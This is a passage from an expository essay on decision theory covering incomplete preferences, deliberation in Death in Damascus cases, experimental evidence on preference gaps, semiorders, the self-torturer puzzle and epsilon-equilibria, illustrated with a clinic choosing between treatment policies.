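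Patients still need treatment while the committee defers, so deferring means keeping the current policy for now. This makes sense for the colleague if trial results are due next month. It makes less sense for the doubtful member, unless hearing from patients might change how she weighs a restricted year. If the committee knows that two policies are exactly equal, it has no reason to defer.

The committee could instead use a secondary criterion, such as which policy needs fewer forms. If it cares about forms, it should have counted them before declaring an exact tie, and if it doesn't, the criterion is just an orderly way of picking. With unranked policies, the committee can care about forms and still be unable to rank the policies after counting them. It may then choose the policy with fewer forms without claiming that it is better overall.

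This can go wrong if the criterion conflicts with the committee's preferences. Suppose L needs the fewest forms, Q needs more, and L⁺ needs the most because of the extra month. If the committee uses the number of forms to settle each unranked comparison, it will move from L⁺ to Q and then from Q to L, even though it prefers L⁺ to L. To prevent this, it needs a criterion that always ranks an option above any other that the committee likes less. The criterion then fills the gaps in the ranking for the purpose of choosing, without requiring anyone to believe that one of the unranked options is better.

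#### Committing oneself

Chang thinks that when an agent's existing reasons don't settle a choice, the agent can create a new reason by committing herself to one option rather than just picking it. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law may commit to music, and its attractions then count for more in her life, so she has most reason to be a musician. If she had merely picked music, her reasons would not have changed, and she could pick law next week.

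Chang allows commitments to create reasons only when the existing reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can use a commitment to make a bad option good or to justify choosing L over L⁺. It is less clear why a commitment should bind an agent who can withdraw it. If she may commit herself to law next week, she faces the same risk as the clinic that keeps changing policies. One committee member's commitment gives her colleagues no reason to agree with her, but the committee can commit itself to a policy by voting.

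Williams describes a related case in which a man called Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a strange machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can make Omega rich by making a small payment now. If Omega is Alpha, paying is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If not, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90.

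Williams explores the view that if Alpha faced this offer many times, with his memory wiped in between, he should sometimes pay and sometimes refuse. Alpha may remain unsettled about who Omega is and keep track of his actions so that they don't conflict. Or he may decide that Omega is Alpha, and this judgement would guide his later choices much as Chang's commitments do. But he would then hold a belief about a question that he thinks has no settled answer, and a commitment to a career or a policy requires no such belief. Commitment therefore seems better suited to a gap in values.

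### When deliberation creates the tie

Sometimes an agent's leaning towards one option makes the other look better. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) retells the best-known example, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along.

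Suppose a traveller in the same position knows that Death wrote his book weeks ago and that, whichever city she chooses, there is a 90 percent chance he predicted it. Survival is worth 10 to her and death 0. She follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, given her current beliefs about things she can't affect, including what is written in the book.

Let p be the probability she gives to going to Aleppo. The probability that Death will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. She survives if he is in the other city, so the expected utilities are

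U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p

U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

If she is sure she will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 1 and Damascus is worth 9. If she is sure she will stay, the values are reversed. The cities have equal value only when p is 0.5, where each is worth 5.

Now suppose going to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 1. Aleppo is worth 8 − 8p, which equals Damascus's 1 + 8p when p is 7/16, or 0.4375. Each city is then worth 4.5. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) uses the same payoffs with a reliability of 99 percent and gives a probability of 0.474, but the calculation above gives 0.449 at that reliability.

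The fee moves the resting point without breaking the tie. The traveller has complete preferences and is exactly indifferent at the resting point, but the sweetening test makes her seem to have a preferential gap. If her beliefs had stayed at 0.5, the fee would have made Damascus better, by 5 to 4. But as she leans towards Damascus, she becomes more confident that Death will be there, which cancels the advantage. Only a fee above 8 would break the tie, because she would then prefer Damascus even if she were sure she would stay. The sweetening test works only if the small improvement doesn't change what the agent believes about the rest of the problem.

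#### Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described how an agent might reach this resting point by raising the probability of an act when it currently looks better than what she expects from the problem as a whole, then recalculating. With the fee, Aleppo's advantage over Damascus is 7 − 16p. If she starts at p = 0.2 and changes p by 0.05 times this advantage in each round, she moves to 0.39, 0.428 and 0.436, and soon settles at 0.4375. If she multiplied by 0.2 instead, she would overshoot and swing between being certain she will go and being certain she will stay. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment leads to equilibrium, and that an agent who adjusts in steps can get there by gradually making them smaller.

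At equilibrium, the agent has two equally good options and still has to choose where to go. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think she should decide from that equilibrium, though for different reasons.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, which he names after the singer Edith Piaf. A traveller who firmly decides on Aleppo can foresee that she will wish she had stayed. Arntzenius therefore requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium when she decides. He treats acting in that state as performing a "mixed" act, which here means going to Aleppo with probability 0.4375. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this proposal relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's view instead.

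Joyce argues that the traveller should deliberate until she reaches equilibrium because she should use all the free evidence she can get before acting. Each time she changes her mind, she learns something about what Death has probably written. At equilibrium she can learn nothing more this way, and she may pick either city.

Both proposals have trouble when deliberation is dangerous or otherwise harmful. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but that Death's sister will immediately kill anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The traveller has a 40 percent chance of surviving if she settles on a city at once, but no chance if she deliberates until she reaches equilibrium.

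Armendt's own view handles this case better. He thinks causal decision theory applies at every moment, using the agent's beliefs at that moment, and doesn't require her to reach equilibrium. If the traveller has to stop at p = 0.2, she should go to Aleppo, which is then worth 6.4 against 2.6 for Damascus. He adds that once people see where such deliberation leads, they can skip the rest and "just pick", and he thinks Arntzenius and Joyce can accept this too. The shortcut is sensible because finding the exact equilibrium is hard in all but the simplest problems.

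#### Is every city as good as the other?

Some critics think a theory that permits either option here is mistaken. Andy Egan's example is Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Mary thinks she probably won't shoot and therefore probably lacks the lesion, so under causal decision theory she should shoot. Egan calls this an irrational policy.

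Armendt replies that once Mary leans towards shooting, she will think she has the lesion, and by the same theory she should then not shoot. She eventually reaches a tie, like the traveller. This answers the charge that the theory requires her to shoot, but the theory still permits her to. If 80 percent of shooters miss, people in her position who shoot get −6 on average, while those who refrain get 0.

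Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news of performing it would be, which gives a clear verdict in both cases. By this standard, Mary should not shoot, and the traveller should stay in Damascus, which is worth 1, because going to Aleppo gives her the same 10 percent chance of survival but is worth 1 less. *Cheating Death in Damascus* agrees with the evidential verdicts in such cases, but rejects evidential theory because of other examples and proposes a third theory. Khan finds that an evidential theorist who becomes fully aware of her own beliefs and desires would come to agree with the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, but that reaching the same agreement in Damascus requires questionable assumptions.

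How the traveller breaks the tie may also affect her chance of survival. *Dicing with death* discusses an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed about tossing a coin. Suppose that going to Aleppo is free again and that the traveller can buy a coin whose result Death can't predict. At equilibrium, each city is worth 5 and tossing the coin is worth 5 minus its price, so causal decision theory recommends not buying it. But *Dicing with death* points out that if deliberation ends in indecision, something else has to break the tie. If that is a habit or a mood that Death can foresee, she will survive only 10 percent of the time, while people who toss the coin survive half the time.

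A causal theorist can correctly answer that, when she has to choose, Death has already written his book and buying a coin won't change it. But if she could adopt a policy before he wrote it, tossing the coin would be worth 5 and picking a city in a way he can predict would be worth 1, so she should be willing to give up almost 4 for the coin.

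## Do people have incomplete preferences, and how do they choose when they do?

If the traveller goes to Aleppo, an observer can't tell whether she preferred it, was indifferent or had to pick somewhere. Researchers who look for gaps in people's preferences have the same problem, because people who are forced to choose will do so even when they can't rank the options. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients choose treatment L over treatment Q. If every patient can rank the treatments and nobody is indifferent, 60 prefer L. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) point out in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* that if some patients can't rank them, the number who prefer L could be anything from 0 to 60.

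Several choices by one person can reveal more than a single choice, as when she picks L over Q and later Q over L⁺. But she may have changed her mind in between or made a mistake. Experimenters therefore either give people an alternative to choosing or look for answers that complete preferences could not produce.

### People who say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, used the first approach with over 1,300 people online. Their subjects compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. The 639 people in the main sample each made 50 comparisons. In each, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know.

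Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to estimate her preferences, then paid her according to what the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. They left "I don't know" answers out of the estimate, so she had a reason to give that answer when a guess might distort the estimate. If "I don't know" had led to a coin toss, people who enjoy coin tosses would also have had a reason to say it.

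In the main sample, 39 percent of people said "I don't know" at least once, and those who did gave that answer 3.3 times out of 50 on average. It made up only about 3 percent of all answers. People seem to have distinguished it from a tie. When a gamble appeared next to an identical copy, 93 percent ranked the two the same and less than 1 percent said they didn't know. The experimenters hid some of the payoffs from a separate group of 200 people, and 76 percent of that group said "I don't know" at least once.

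The main weakness is the payment method. Subjects knew little about how the estimate worked, and honest answers were not guaranteed to pay the most. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) add in *Difficult Decisions* that a subject who would rather randomise than take either gamble could not convey this to the algorithm.

Nielsen and Rigotti also asked whether the gaps came from beliefs or from tastes. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. Among new subjects who were told the exact probability, 37 percent still reported one. Most of these people seem to have been more like the clinic's doubtful member than the colleague who is waiting for a larger trial.

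#### From 39 percent to 98 percent

The same subjects also made the same comparisons when they had to rank one gamble higher. They reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free not to state one. Nielsen and Rigotti treat such a reversal as an "indirectly revealed" gap in the person's preferences. Of all subjects, 95 percent reversed a preference at least once, and 98 percent either did so or said "I don't know" at least once.

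One reversal is weak evidence, though. Someone with complete preferences who pressed the wrong button in a random 5 percent of 45 comparisons would have a 90 percent chance of at least one reversal. The pattern of reversals is stronger evidence, because they were most common in the same comparisons where other people said they didn't know. The correlation across comparisons was about 0.8 for both reference gambles. But people may also make more mistakes when two gambles are close in value, and Nielsen and Rigotti grant that they can't distinguish gaps from random variation in choice. The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people have any gaps, and the 39 percent figure is a better estimate of how many have gaps they know about.

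### Answers that no complete ranking explains

Halevy and colleagues took the second approach. They asked 218 students which of two shapes was larger, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for a winning bet. Everyone prefers more money, so any gap in the students' preferences had to come from their beliefs about the shapes.

For each shape, a student stated what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as a bet on that shape. She could give a single number or a range. If the lottery's actual chance fell within her range, she got the lottery or the bet with equal probability. She could also mix bets on the two shapes in any proportion.

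Answering with a range does not prove that her preferences are incomplete, because some people with complete preferences like to hedge. But hedging has limits. Suppose she answers "45 to 55 percent" for both shapes.

1. At a lottery chance of 54 percent, she has chosen an even mix of the lottery and a bet on the left shape over the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, the mix must be at least as good as the lottery.
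2. The same holds for the mix of the lottery and a bet on the right shape.
3. If two options are each at least as good as a third, someone who likes to hedge should find a coin toss between them at least as good too. **(Economists call such preferences convex.)**
4. Half the time, this toss gives her the 54 percent lottery. The other half, it gives her a bet on a randomly selected shape, which wins 50 percent of the time. Her overall chance of winning is 52 percent.
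5. So a 52 percent chance must be at least as good to her as a 54 percent chance, which is absurd.

If her preferences are incomplete, the argument fails at the first step, because choosing the mix shows only that she did not prefer the lottery.

Students gave at least one range in 41 percent of rounds. In 43 percent of those rounds, their answers fitted no complete and convex preferences, even under a weak form of transitivity. That is about a sixth of all rounds, or about a fifth counting rounds in which students gave only single numbers that also failed this test. A narrower family of complete rankings, which includes worst-case choice, failed to fit the answers in 90 percent of the rounds with ranges. Seventy-three percent of students had at least one round in which their answers fitted no complete and convex preferences, and 42 percent had three or more such rounds out of 12.

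Halevy and colleagues call their estimate of incompleteness a lower bound, since people with incomplete preferences may also give answers that fit complete ones. But because their method infers incompleteness by elimination, a student with complete preferences could still fail the test by violating convexity or by considering several questions together instead of one at a time. Their case against completeness is stronger because Bewley's simpler model, which drops completeness, fits the average answers well. If a student's range for the left shape is 40 to 70 percent, Bewley's model predicts 30 to 60 percent for the right, so the four bounds should average 50 percent. In 51 percent of the rounds with ranges, the bounds averaged between 49 and 51 percent.

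### Gaps between options that differ in kind

Nielsen and Rigotti found that people had more trouble ranking gambles that were less alike. They treated each gamble's two payoffs as coordinates and measured its distance from a reference gamble with payoffs of $14 and $2. Gambles that people ranked the same as the reference were about 6.0 away from it on average, while those they couldn't rank against it were 9.2 away.

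Distance here means a difference in payoffs, so two distant gambles can still be close in value. Another gamble in the experiment paid $5 if the word was not a verb and $19 if it was. If the chance of a verb is one third, this gamble is worth about $9.67 on average, and the $14 and $2 gamble is worth $10. These values are nearly equal, but one gamble pays more when the word is a verb and the other when it is not, so comparing them requires a judgement about risk.

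Halevy and colleagues found something similar with shapes. Each student saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with essentially the same areas. Squares can be compared by the length of one side, but rectangles require both height and width. Students bet on the larger shape about as often for squares (58 percent) as for rectangles (55 percent), yet their answers differed.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
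|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 percent for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| At least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Fits no complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

Uncertain students tended to call the bets equal when they had one dimension to compare, but were more likely to give a range when they had two. L and Q also differ in two respects, length and quality of life, and real policies usually differ in many more. Two treatments with the same quality of life and lifespans a month apart should be much easier to compare, even though they are more alike than L and Q.

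### Leaving it to chance

When people can't rank two options, many randomise. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) showed students two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and told them the mix in only one. Drawing a ball of the winning colour paid €15. Over 21 decisions, the known urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. In each decision, a student could choose an urn or leave the choice to a fair random device.

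This works as a repeated sweetening test. If a student is indifferent between the urns when the known one has 45 winning balls, she should prefer the known urn when it has 50 and the unknown urn when the known one has 40. Under standard theories with complete preferences, she should delegate to chance at most once. But 48 percent of students did so at least twice. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, only about 10 percent delegated at least twice, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

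The samples were small. Cettolin and Riedl analysed only 35 of the 55 students in the main experiment, after excluding those who had chosen plainly worse options. The option was also labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", although Cettolin and Riedl interpret repeated use of it as a sign of incomplete preferences.

Someone might also delegate because she likes randomising. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a second experiment with a small charge for randomising. Among those who had delegated repeatedly, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences and about a third as if they had a taste for randomising, while the rest fitted both descriptions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly a quarter of all participants had gaps that a taste for randomising can't explain. The test may miss some people with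 gaps, because someone who can't rank the coin toss against either urn may still be unable to rank them when the toss costs a few cents, and so may still choose the toss.

Halevy and colleagues also separated the motives for randomising. Students mixed their bets in 63 percent of rounds. Indifference explains 32 percent of these cases and hedging could explain another 38 percent, which leaves 30 percent that fit no complete and convex preferences. Someone who randomises may therefore have incomplete preferences, but may instead be indifferent or hedging.

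### Putting the choice off

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones. He couldn't decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested whether people would give up a small improvement to postpone a choice. Their subjects considered a gamble and a sure sum of money. They could commit at once to a slightly improved version of either, or keep both original options open and choose a week later. Someone indifferent between the originals should commit, because she prefers either improved version to both of them. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that subjects postponed often enough to make preferences "significantly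 incomplete". But a person with complete preferences might also wait because she expects her tastes to change or wants to keep her options open.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues had students choose from 26 sets of two to five headsets, drawn from five headsets with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose from every set, while the other could defer at a cost of £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Of the 154 students who could defer, 35 percent did so at least once, and these students deferred in nearly half of the sets.

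In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' model of *dominant choice*, a person chooses an option only if she finds it at least as good as every other option in the set, and otherwise defers. The model fits Schelling's behaviour if he could not rank the two encyclopedias but preferred each of them to none. For more than 80 percent of the students who deferred, it fitted better than a complete ranking, and for 30 percent it fitted perfectly. That is some evidence of incomplete preferences, but the students might have deferred for other reasons. In the first experiment, for example, they knew they could try the headsets on before making a final choice.

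#### Are forced choices less consistent?

Among students who had to choose every time, 57 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 71 percent of those who could defer. But people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, which reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

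The difference was larger among students who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. Of these, 47 percent were fully consistent when forced to choose, compared with 78 percent when they could defer. Decisive students were about equally consistent either way.

Nielsen and Rigotti found intransitive patterns in 4.0 percent of forced choices, compared with 1.7 percent when people could say that two gambles were tied or that they didn't know. Counting intransitive patterns that involve ties raises the second figure to 3.3 percent. So forcing people to choose seems to make them less consistent, but the effect is modest for simple gambles and goods.

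#### Telling ties from gaps

Deferral also helps to distinguish gaps in people's preferences from ties if they can choose more than one option at a time. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let 273 people select as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 sets. About half could also defer for 30 pence. Under the dominant-choice model, two pairs are tied if a person always selects or rejects them together, and she can't rank them if she never selects either when both are available.

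Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models, one with a complete ranking and two that allow gaps in the ranking. The choices of 56 percent of people came within 10 percent of a perfect fit to at least one model. The complete ranking fitted 34 percent of people best, and a model with gaps fitted 22 percent best. Nearly two thirds of those with gaps also had ties, which suggests that people really do have both. However, one of the models with gaps lets people choose any option that no other option beats, so the same choices would fit it if every tie were a gap. No model closely fitted the other 44 percent of people, which also leaves plenty of room for other explanations.

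Some gaps in people's preferences may close with practice. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between gambles and could defer at a small cost. By the end, 57.5 percent of them made choices that fitted a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice as many as at the beginning, and people were deciding faster. They received no feedback, so they may have worked out what they preferred, but they may also have settled on a rule of thumb that fills gaps the same way each time.

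### Keeping the status quo

An agent who can't rank her options can keep the one she already has, and in the original form of Bewley's model she does. This is one possible explanation of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Suppose one clinic uses L and another uses Q, and neither can rank them. Each clinic will keep its policy, so an observer may think they have opposite preferences. The clinic that uses L might decline to switch to Q even if Q were improved by an extra month of life.

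Gaps can therefore produce status quo bias when there is a current option to fall back on, and deferral when there isn't. Gerasimou contrasts his model, which applies when there is no current option, with a 2008 model by the economist Mark Dean, in which status quo bias grows with the number of alternatives. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that the number of alternatives had almost no effect on how often people deferred. This is consistent with the dominant-choice model, because an added option may be one that the person prefers to all the rest.

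None of these experiments tests whether gaps in preferences cause status quo bias. People might also keep what they have out of habit, or because switching takes effort.

#### An election in Ohio

Outside the laboratory, Beresteanu and Rigotti used votes from Lorain County to study two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. More than 20 percent of the people who went to the polls did not vote in these races, which is a form of declining to choose. The ballot did not list the candidates' parties, and the order of their names varied by precinct.

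If every voter could rank the candidates, and ties were rare enough to ignore, the order of names on the ballot should not affect the result. Voters' preferences are unlikely to differ between precincts in a way that matches the order, so a change in vote shares when the order changes suggests that some voters had no ranking. Beresteanu and Rigotti found a noticeable but small effect on their estimates.

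These voters did not necessarily have lasting gaps in their preferences. Many may never have read about the candidates, and a few minutes of research might have given them a clear favourite.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Evidence of a gap | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Said "I don't know" at least once | 39% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Said "I don't know" or reversed a preference | 98% |
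| Halevy and colleagues | At least one answer that fits no complete and convex preferences | 73% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Delegated to chance more than once | 48% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Paid to defer at least once | 35% |
| Gerasimou | Choices best fitted a model with gaps | 22% |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from differences in what counts as evidence. Most of the figures count anyone who shows even one sign of a gap, so they tend to rise with the number of questions. The share of *comparisons* with a gap is much lower. It was about 3 percent for Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, and students in the headset experiments deferred in about one set out of six.

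How often people say they are unsure also depends on what happens when they do. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a 2015 experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer in which people could mark themselves as unsure but still had to give a best estimate, which determined their payment. In that experiment, 87 percent were unsure at least once. In experiments from the 1980s, where the experimenter chose for people who answered "I do not know", only about 10 percent were undecided.

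Finally, people can report only the gaps they notice. Randomising and reversals may also reflect gaps people are unaware of, but they can result from mistakes or a taste for randomising too. It seems safe to conclude that a substantial minority of people know of some options they can't rank, even in simple choices. The experiments don't establish that almost everybody has gaps, or that gaps are common in everyday decisions.

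### Asking patients about a policy

Suppose the clinic surveys its patients before choosing between L and Q. If the form offers only those two answers, patients who can't rank the treatments will look just like those with a clear preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses the same problem for decisions about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a recipient with one dependent who would live 10 more years and a recipient with no dependents who would live 20 more, and a forced answer doesn't show how conflicted the participant was.

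The clinic should therefore offer "equally good" and "I can't say" as separate answers. A small advantage such as lower cost should decide the choice only for patients who call the treatments equal. The clinic could ask patients who answer "I can't say" what makes the comparison hard. Nielsen and Rigotti's results on tastes suggest that many could be torn between length and quality of life. More trial data probably won't help them.

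Gaps also make it harder to predict how patients will respond to a change. If everyone had a complete ranking, making L more attractive could never reduce the number who choose it. But Beresteanu and Rigotti show that the number can fall when some people can't rank the options, because they may switch to Q unpredictably. So if fewer patients chose L after the clinic improved it, the clinic couldn't conclude that the change had made L worse for them.

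## How much is lost by treating nearly equal policies as equal?

Suppose the patients' answers lead the committee to trust the multiplication after all, so that L is worth 14 quality-adjusted years per patient and Q is worth 13.5. The committee has dozens of other protocols to compare, so to save time its chair proposes a rule that two policies count as equal if their scores differ by half a year or less. The clinic may then adopt either.

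The rule permits any policy X whose score v(X) is at least v(best) − e, where e is the threshold. A committee that uses the rule once therefore loses at most e. If two policies' scores differ by d and the committee picks one at random, it loses d/2 on average. These figures assume a scale that everyone accepts, so they don't apply to policies the committee can't rank.

### Small losses at every step

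Half a year per patient already came to 500 years over a thousand patients. In general, an agent who gives up e at each of n steps loses up to ne. If she discounts the future, so that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, she loses up to

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 10, or a hundred times the loss at the first step.

The formula holds only if e is the most she can lose from a single choice, including the value of later opportunities it closes off. Let D be the most she can lose in total by following her rule, whatever situation she starts from. Her first choice loses at most e. From the next step on she loses at most D, which is worth γD now. So D ≤ e + γD, and therefore D ≤ e/(1 − γ). If she compares only immediate results, there is no such limit. For example, a clinic may miss a tumour if it skips a follow-up scan because the scan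 adds almost nothing this month.

One remedy is for the agent to first choose the most she is willing to lose in total. To lose no more than 0.1 when γ is 0.99, she can ignore only differences of up to 0.001 at each step. Or she can compare complete plans and ignore differences of up to 0.1 between their totals.

Comparing discounted totals can hide a large loss in the distant future, though. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) describes a player who can continue a game without loss or end it and lose 1. If γ is 0.99, planning to end the game after 230 rounds lowers her discounted total by only 0.099 when judged from the start, so the plan falls within a threshold of 0.1. But when she ends the game, she loses a full point and gains nothing. To avoid this, she has to apply the threshold again at each later step, to the value of the rest of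 the plan as judged from that step.

### Coffee cups and pain settings

An agent that uses a threshold can also go wrong if it makes a series of small changes and compares each option only with the one before. The coffee cups mentioned earlier come from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) retells Luce's version, which has 401 cups, from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

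Luce called a ranking that overlooks such small differences a semiorder. A strict preference ≻ is a semiorder if it meets three conditions:

- No option is preferred to itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any z, either w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that preferences over a finite set of options meet these conditions exactly when there is a scale u and a fixed threshold δ such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. The third condition holds because if w beats x and x beats y, each by more than δ, then w and y are more than 2δ apart, so no z can be within δ of both w and y.

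The committee can use this condition to distinguish near equality from a gap. A single noticeable improvement may not be enough, because Q could lie halfway between L and an improved L, within the threshold of both. But suppose the doubtful member prefers L with two extra months to L with one, and L with one to plain L, and still can't rank any of the three against Q. No scale with a fixed threshold can produce those answers, so she isn't merely overlooking small differences.

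Real thresholds may not be fixed. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law, from 1834, that the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the amount already there. A hundredth of a cube is 1 percent of the sugar in the first cup, but only 0.2 percent in the last. The paper also describes the standard theory of choice as an idealisation that sets the smallest noticeable difference to zero.

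#### Where should the self-torturer stop?

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) introduced a man who gets $10,000 each time he turns up his pain by one setting. He prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes as a loop. No scale can represent all of these preferences. If his well-being does fall on a scale, at least one step must leave him worse off, even though he can't feel the difference.

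Suppose each payment adds one point to his total and the pain at setting n subtracts n²/400 points. His total is then n − n²/400, which peaks at 100 points at setting 200 and falls to −1,500 at setting 1,000. The last step lowers his total the most, by just under 4 points. If he treats any drop of up to 4 points as no drop at all, and compares each setting only with the one he is at, he never finds a reason to stop.

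He does much better if he compares each new setting with the best one so far, which he can do because the device lets him try all the settings once a week before he decides whether to move up. He advances to 240, where he has 96 points, and refuses 241, which would put him more than 4 points below his best. With this rule, the loss never exceeds e, however many steps there are, because the standard of comparison never falls. A clinic that revises its protocol every year can also compare each proposal with the best protocol it has used, instead of with last year's.

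Stopping between settings 240 and 241 is arbitrary, since they feel the same. But stopping a little earlier or later would make the self-torturer only slightly worse off, whereas never stopping would be a disaster. Quinn's solution was to make a plan. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* quotes his principle that a reasonable strategy remains binding if the agent correctly foresaw everything that happened afterwards, including her own later preferences. The self-torturer knew from the start that one more step would always look attractive, so he has no reason to reconsider when it does at 240. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, likewise considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Comparing with the best setting so far also works for someone who never made a plan, provided he remembers what the earlier settings were like.

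### When other people ignore small differences too

The limit of e on the loss assumes that everything else stays the same. If other people also ignore small differences, their choices may change, and the outcome can be very different.

In Mailath and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play a known number of rounds, both will defect in the last one and so, by backward induction, in every round before it.

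Now suppose each player accepts any strategy that comes within 0.1 of the best she could do against the other's strategy. They play 231 rounds with γ = 0.99, and each cooperates until the other defects. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains one point. Discounted to the start, that point is worth 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.099. This is less than 0.1, so both players accept their strategies. They cooperate throughout and get about 180 points each, instead of nothing.

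The result depends on when players judge the loss. If they judge each choice when they make it, the extra point from defecting in the last round counts as a full point, and Mailath and colleagues show that any threshold below 1 leaves permanent defection as the only equilibrium. If players judge everything from the start, a small enough threshold also rules out cooperation for any fixed number of rounds, but longer games allow cooperation at smaller thresholds. With a threshold of 0.01, for instance, 460 rounds are enough for full cooperation.

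The economist Roy Radner introduced epsilon-equilibrium in a 1980 paper on cartels, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, reprinted in Daughety (2009). If firms accept nearly optimal responses, and their industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel can last for any given length of time, raising the firms' profits and the prices their customers pay. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, all the equilibria are close to ordinary competition.

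Radner applied his threshold to average payoffs. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, note the objection that a small average shortfall can be large in total. For example, a player who accepts a loss of 0.01 per round may give up 100 points over 10,000 rounds. They also consider a limit on the total loss, but a loss that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what is left of it near the end. Even when both limits apply, they prove that sufficiently patient players in a long enough game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, finds that in games where payoffs vary smoothly, very small thresholds allow full cooperation until very near the end.

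These results help explain how people behave. *Games With Tolerant Players* (Ghosh and Halpern, 2017) uses players' tolerances to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and in games where people contribute to a shared good. Benoît and Krishna also think models with players who settle for "good enough" match observed behaviour in finite games better than models that treat the game as endless. But tolerance only makes cooperation possible. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and a theory that allows almost any outcome is little help in predicting what two particular players will do.

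Tolerance can also prevent cooperation that would otherwise be easy. Suppose a thousand clinics can share their patient data. A clinic that shares loses 1 point but gives every clinic, including itself, 1.05 points. Each clinic therefore gains 0.05 points by sharing, whatever the others do, so clinics that act on every difference will all share, and each ends up with 1,049 points. If they all ignore differences of up to 0.1 points, they may all keep their data to themselves and end up with 0. Each clinic's own decision accounts for only 0.05 of the 1,049 points it misses out on.

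*Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026) describes a similar pattern in politics, where many climate policies impose real sacrifices on voters but make no meaningful difference on their own. It quotes the former British prime minister Tony Blair, who wrote in 2025 that people in rich countries resent such sacrifices because they know the effect on global emissions is minimal. A government that rejects each policy for this reason reasons like the self-torturer when he compares each setting only with the last. It would do better to choose a target for total emissions first and then judge each policy by whether the target can be reached without it.

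### What ignoring a difference saves

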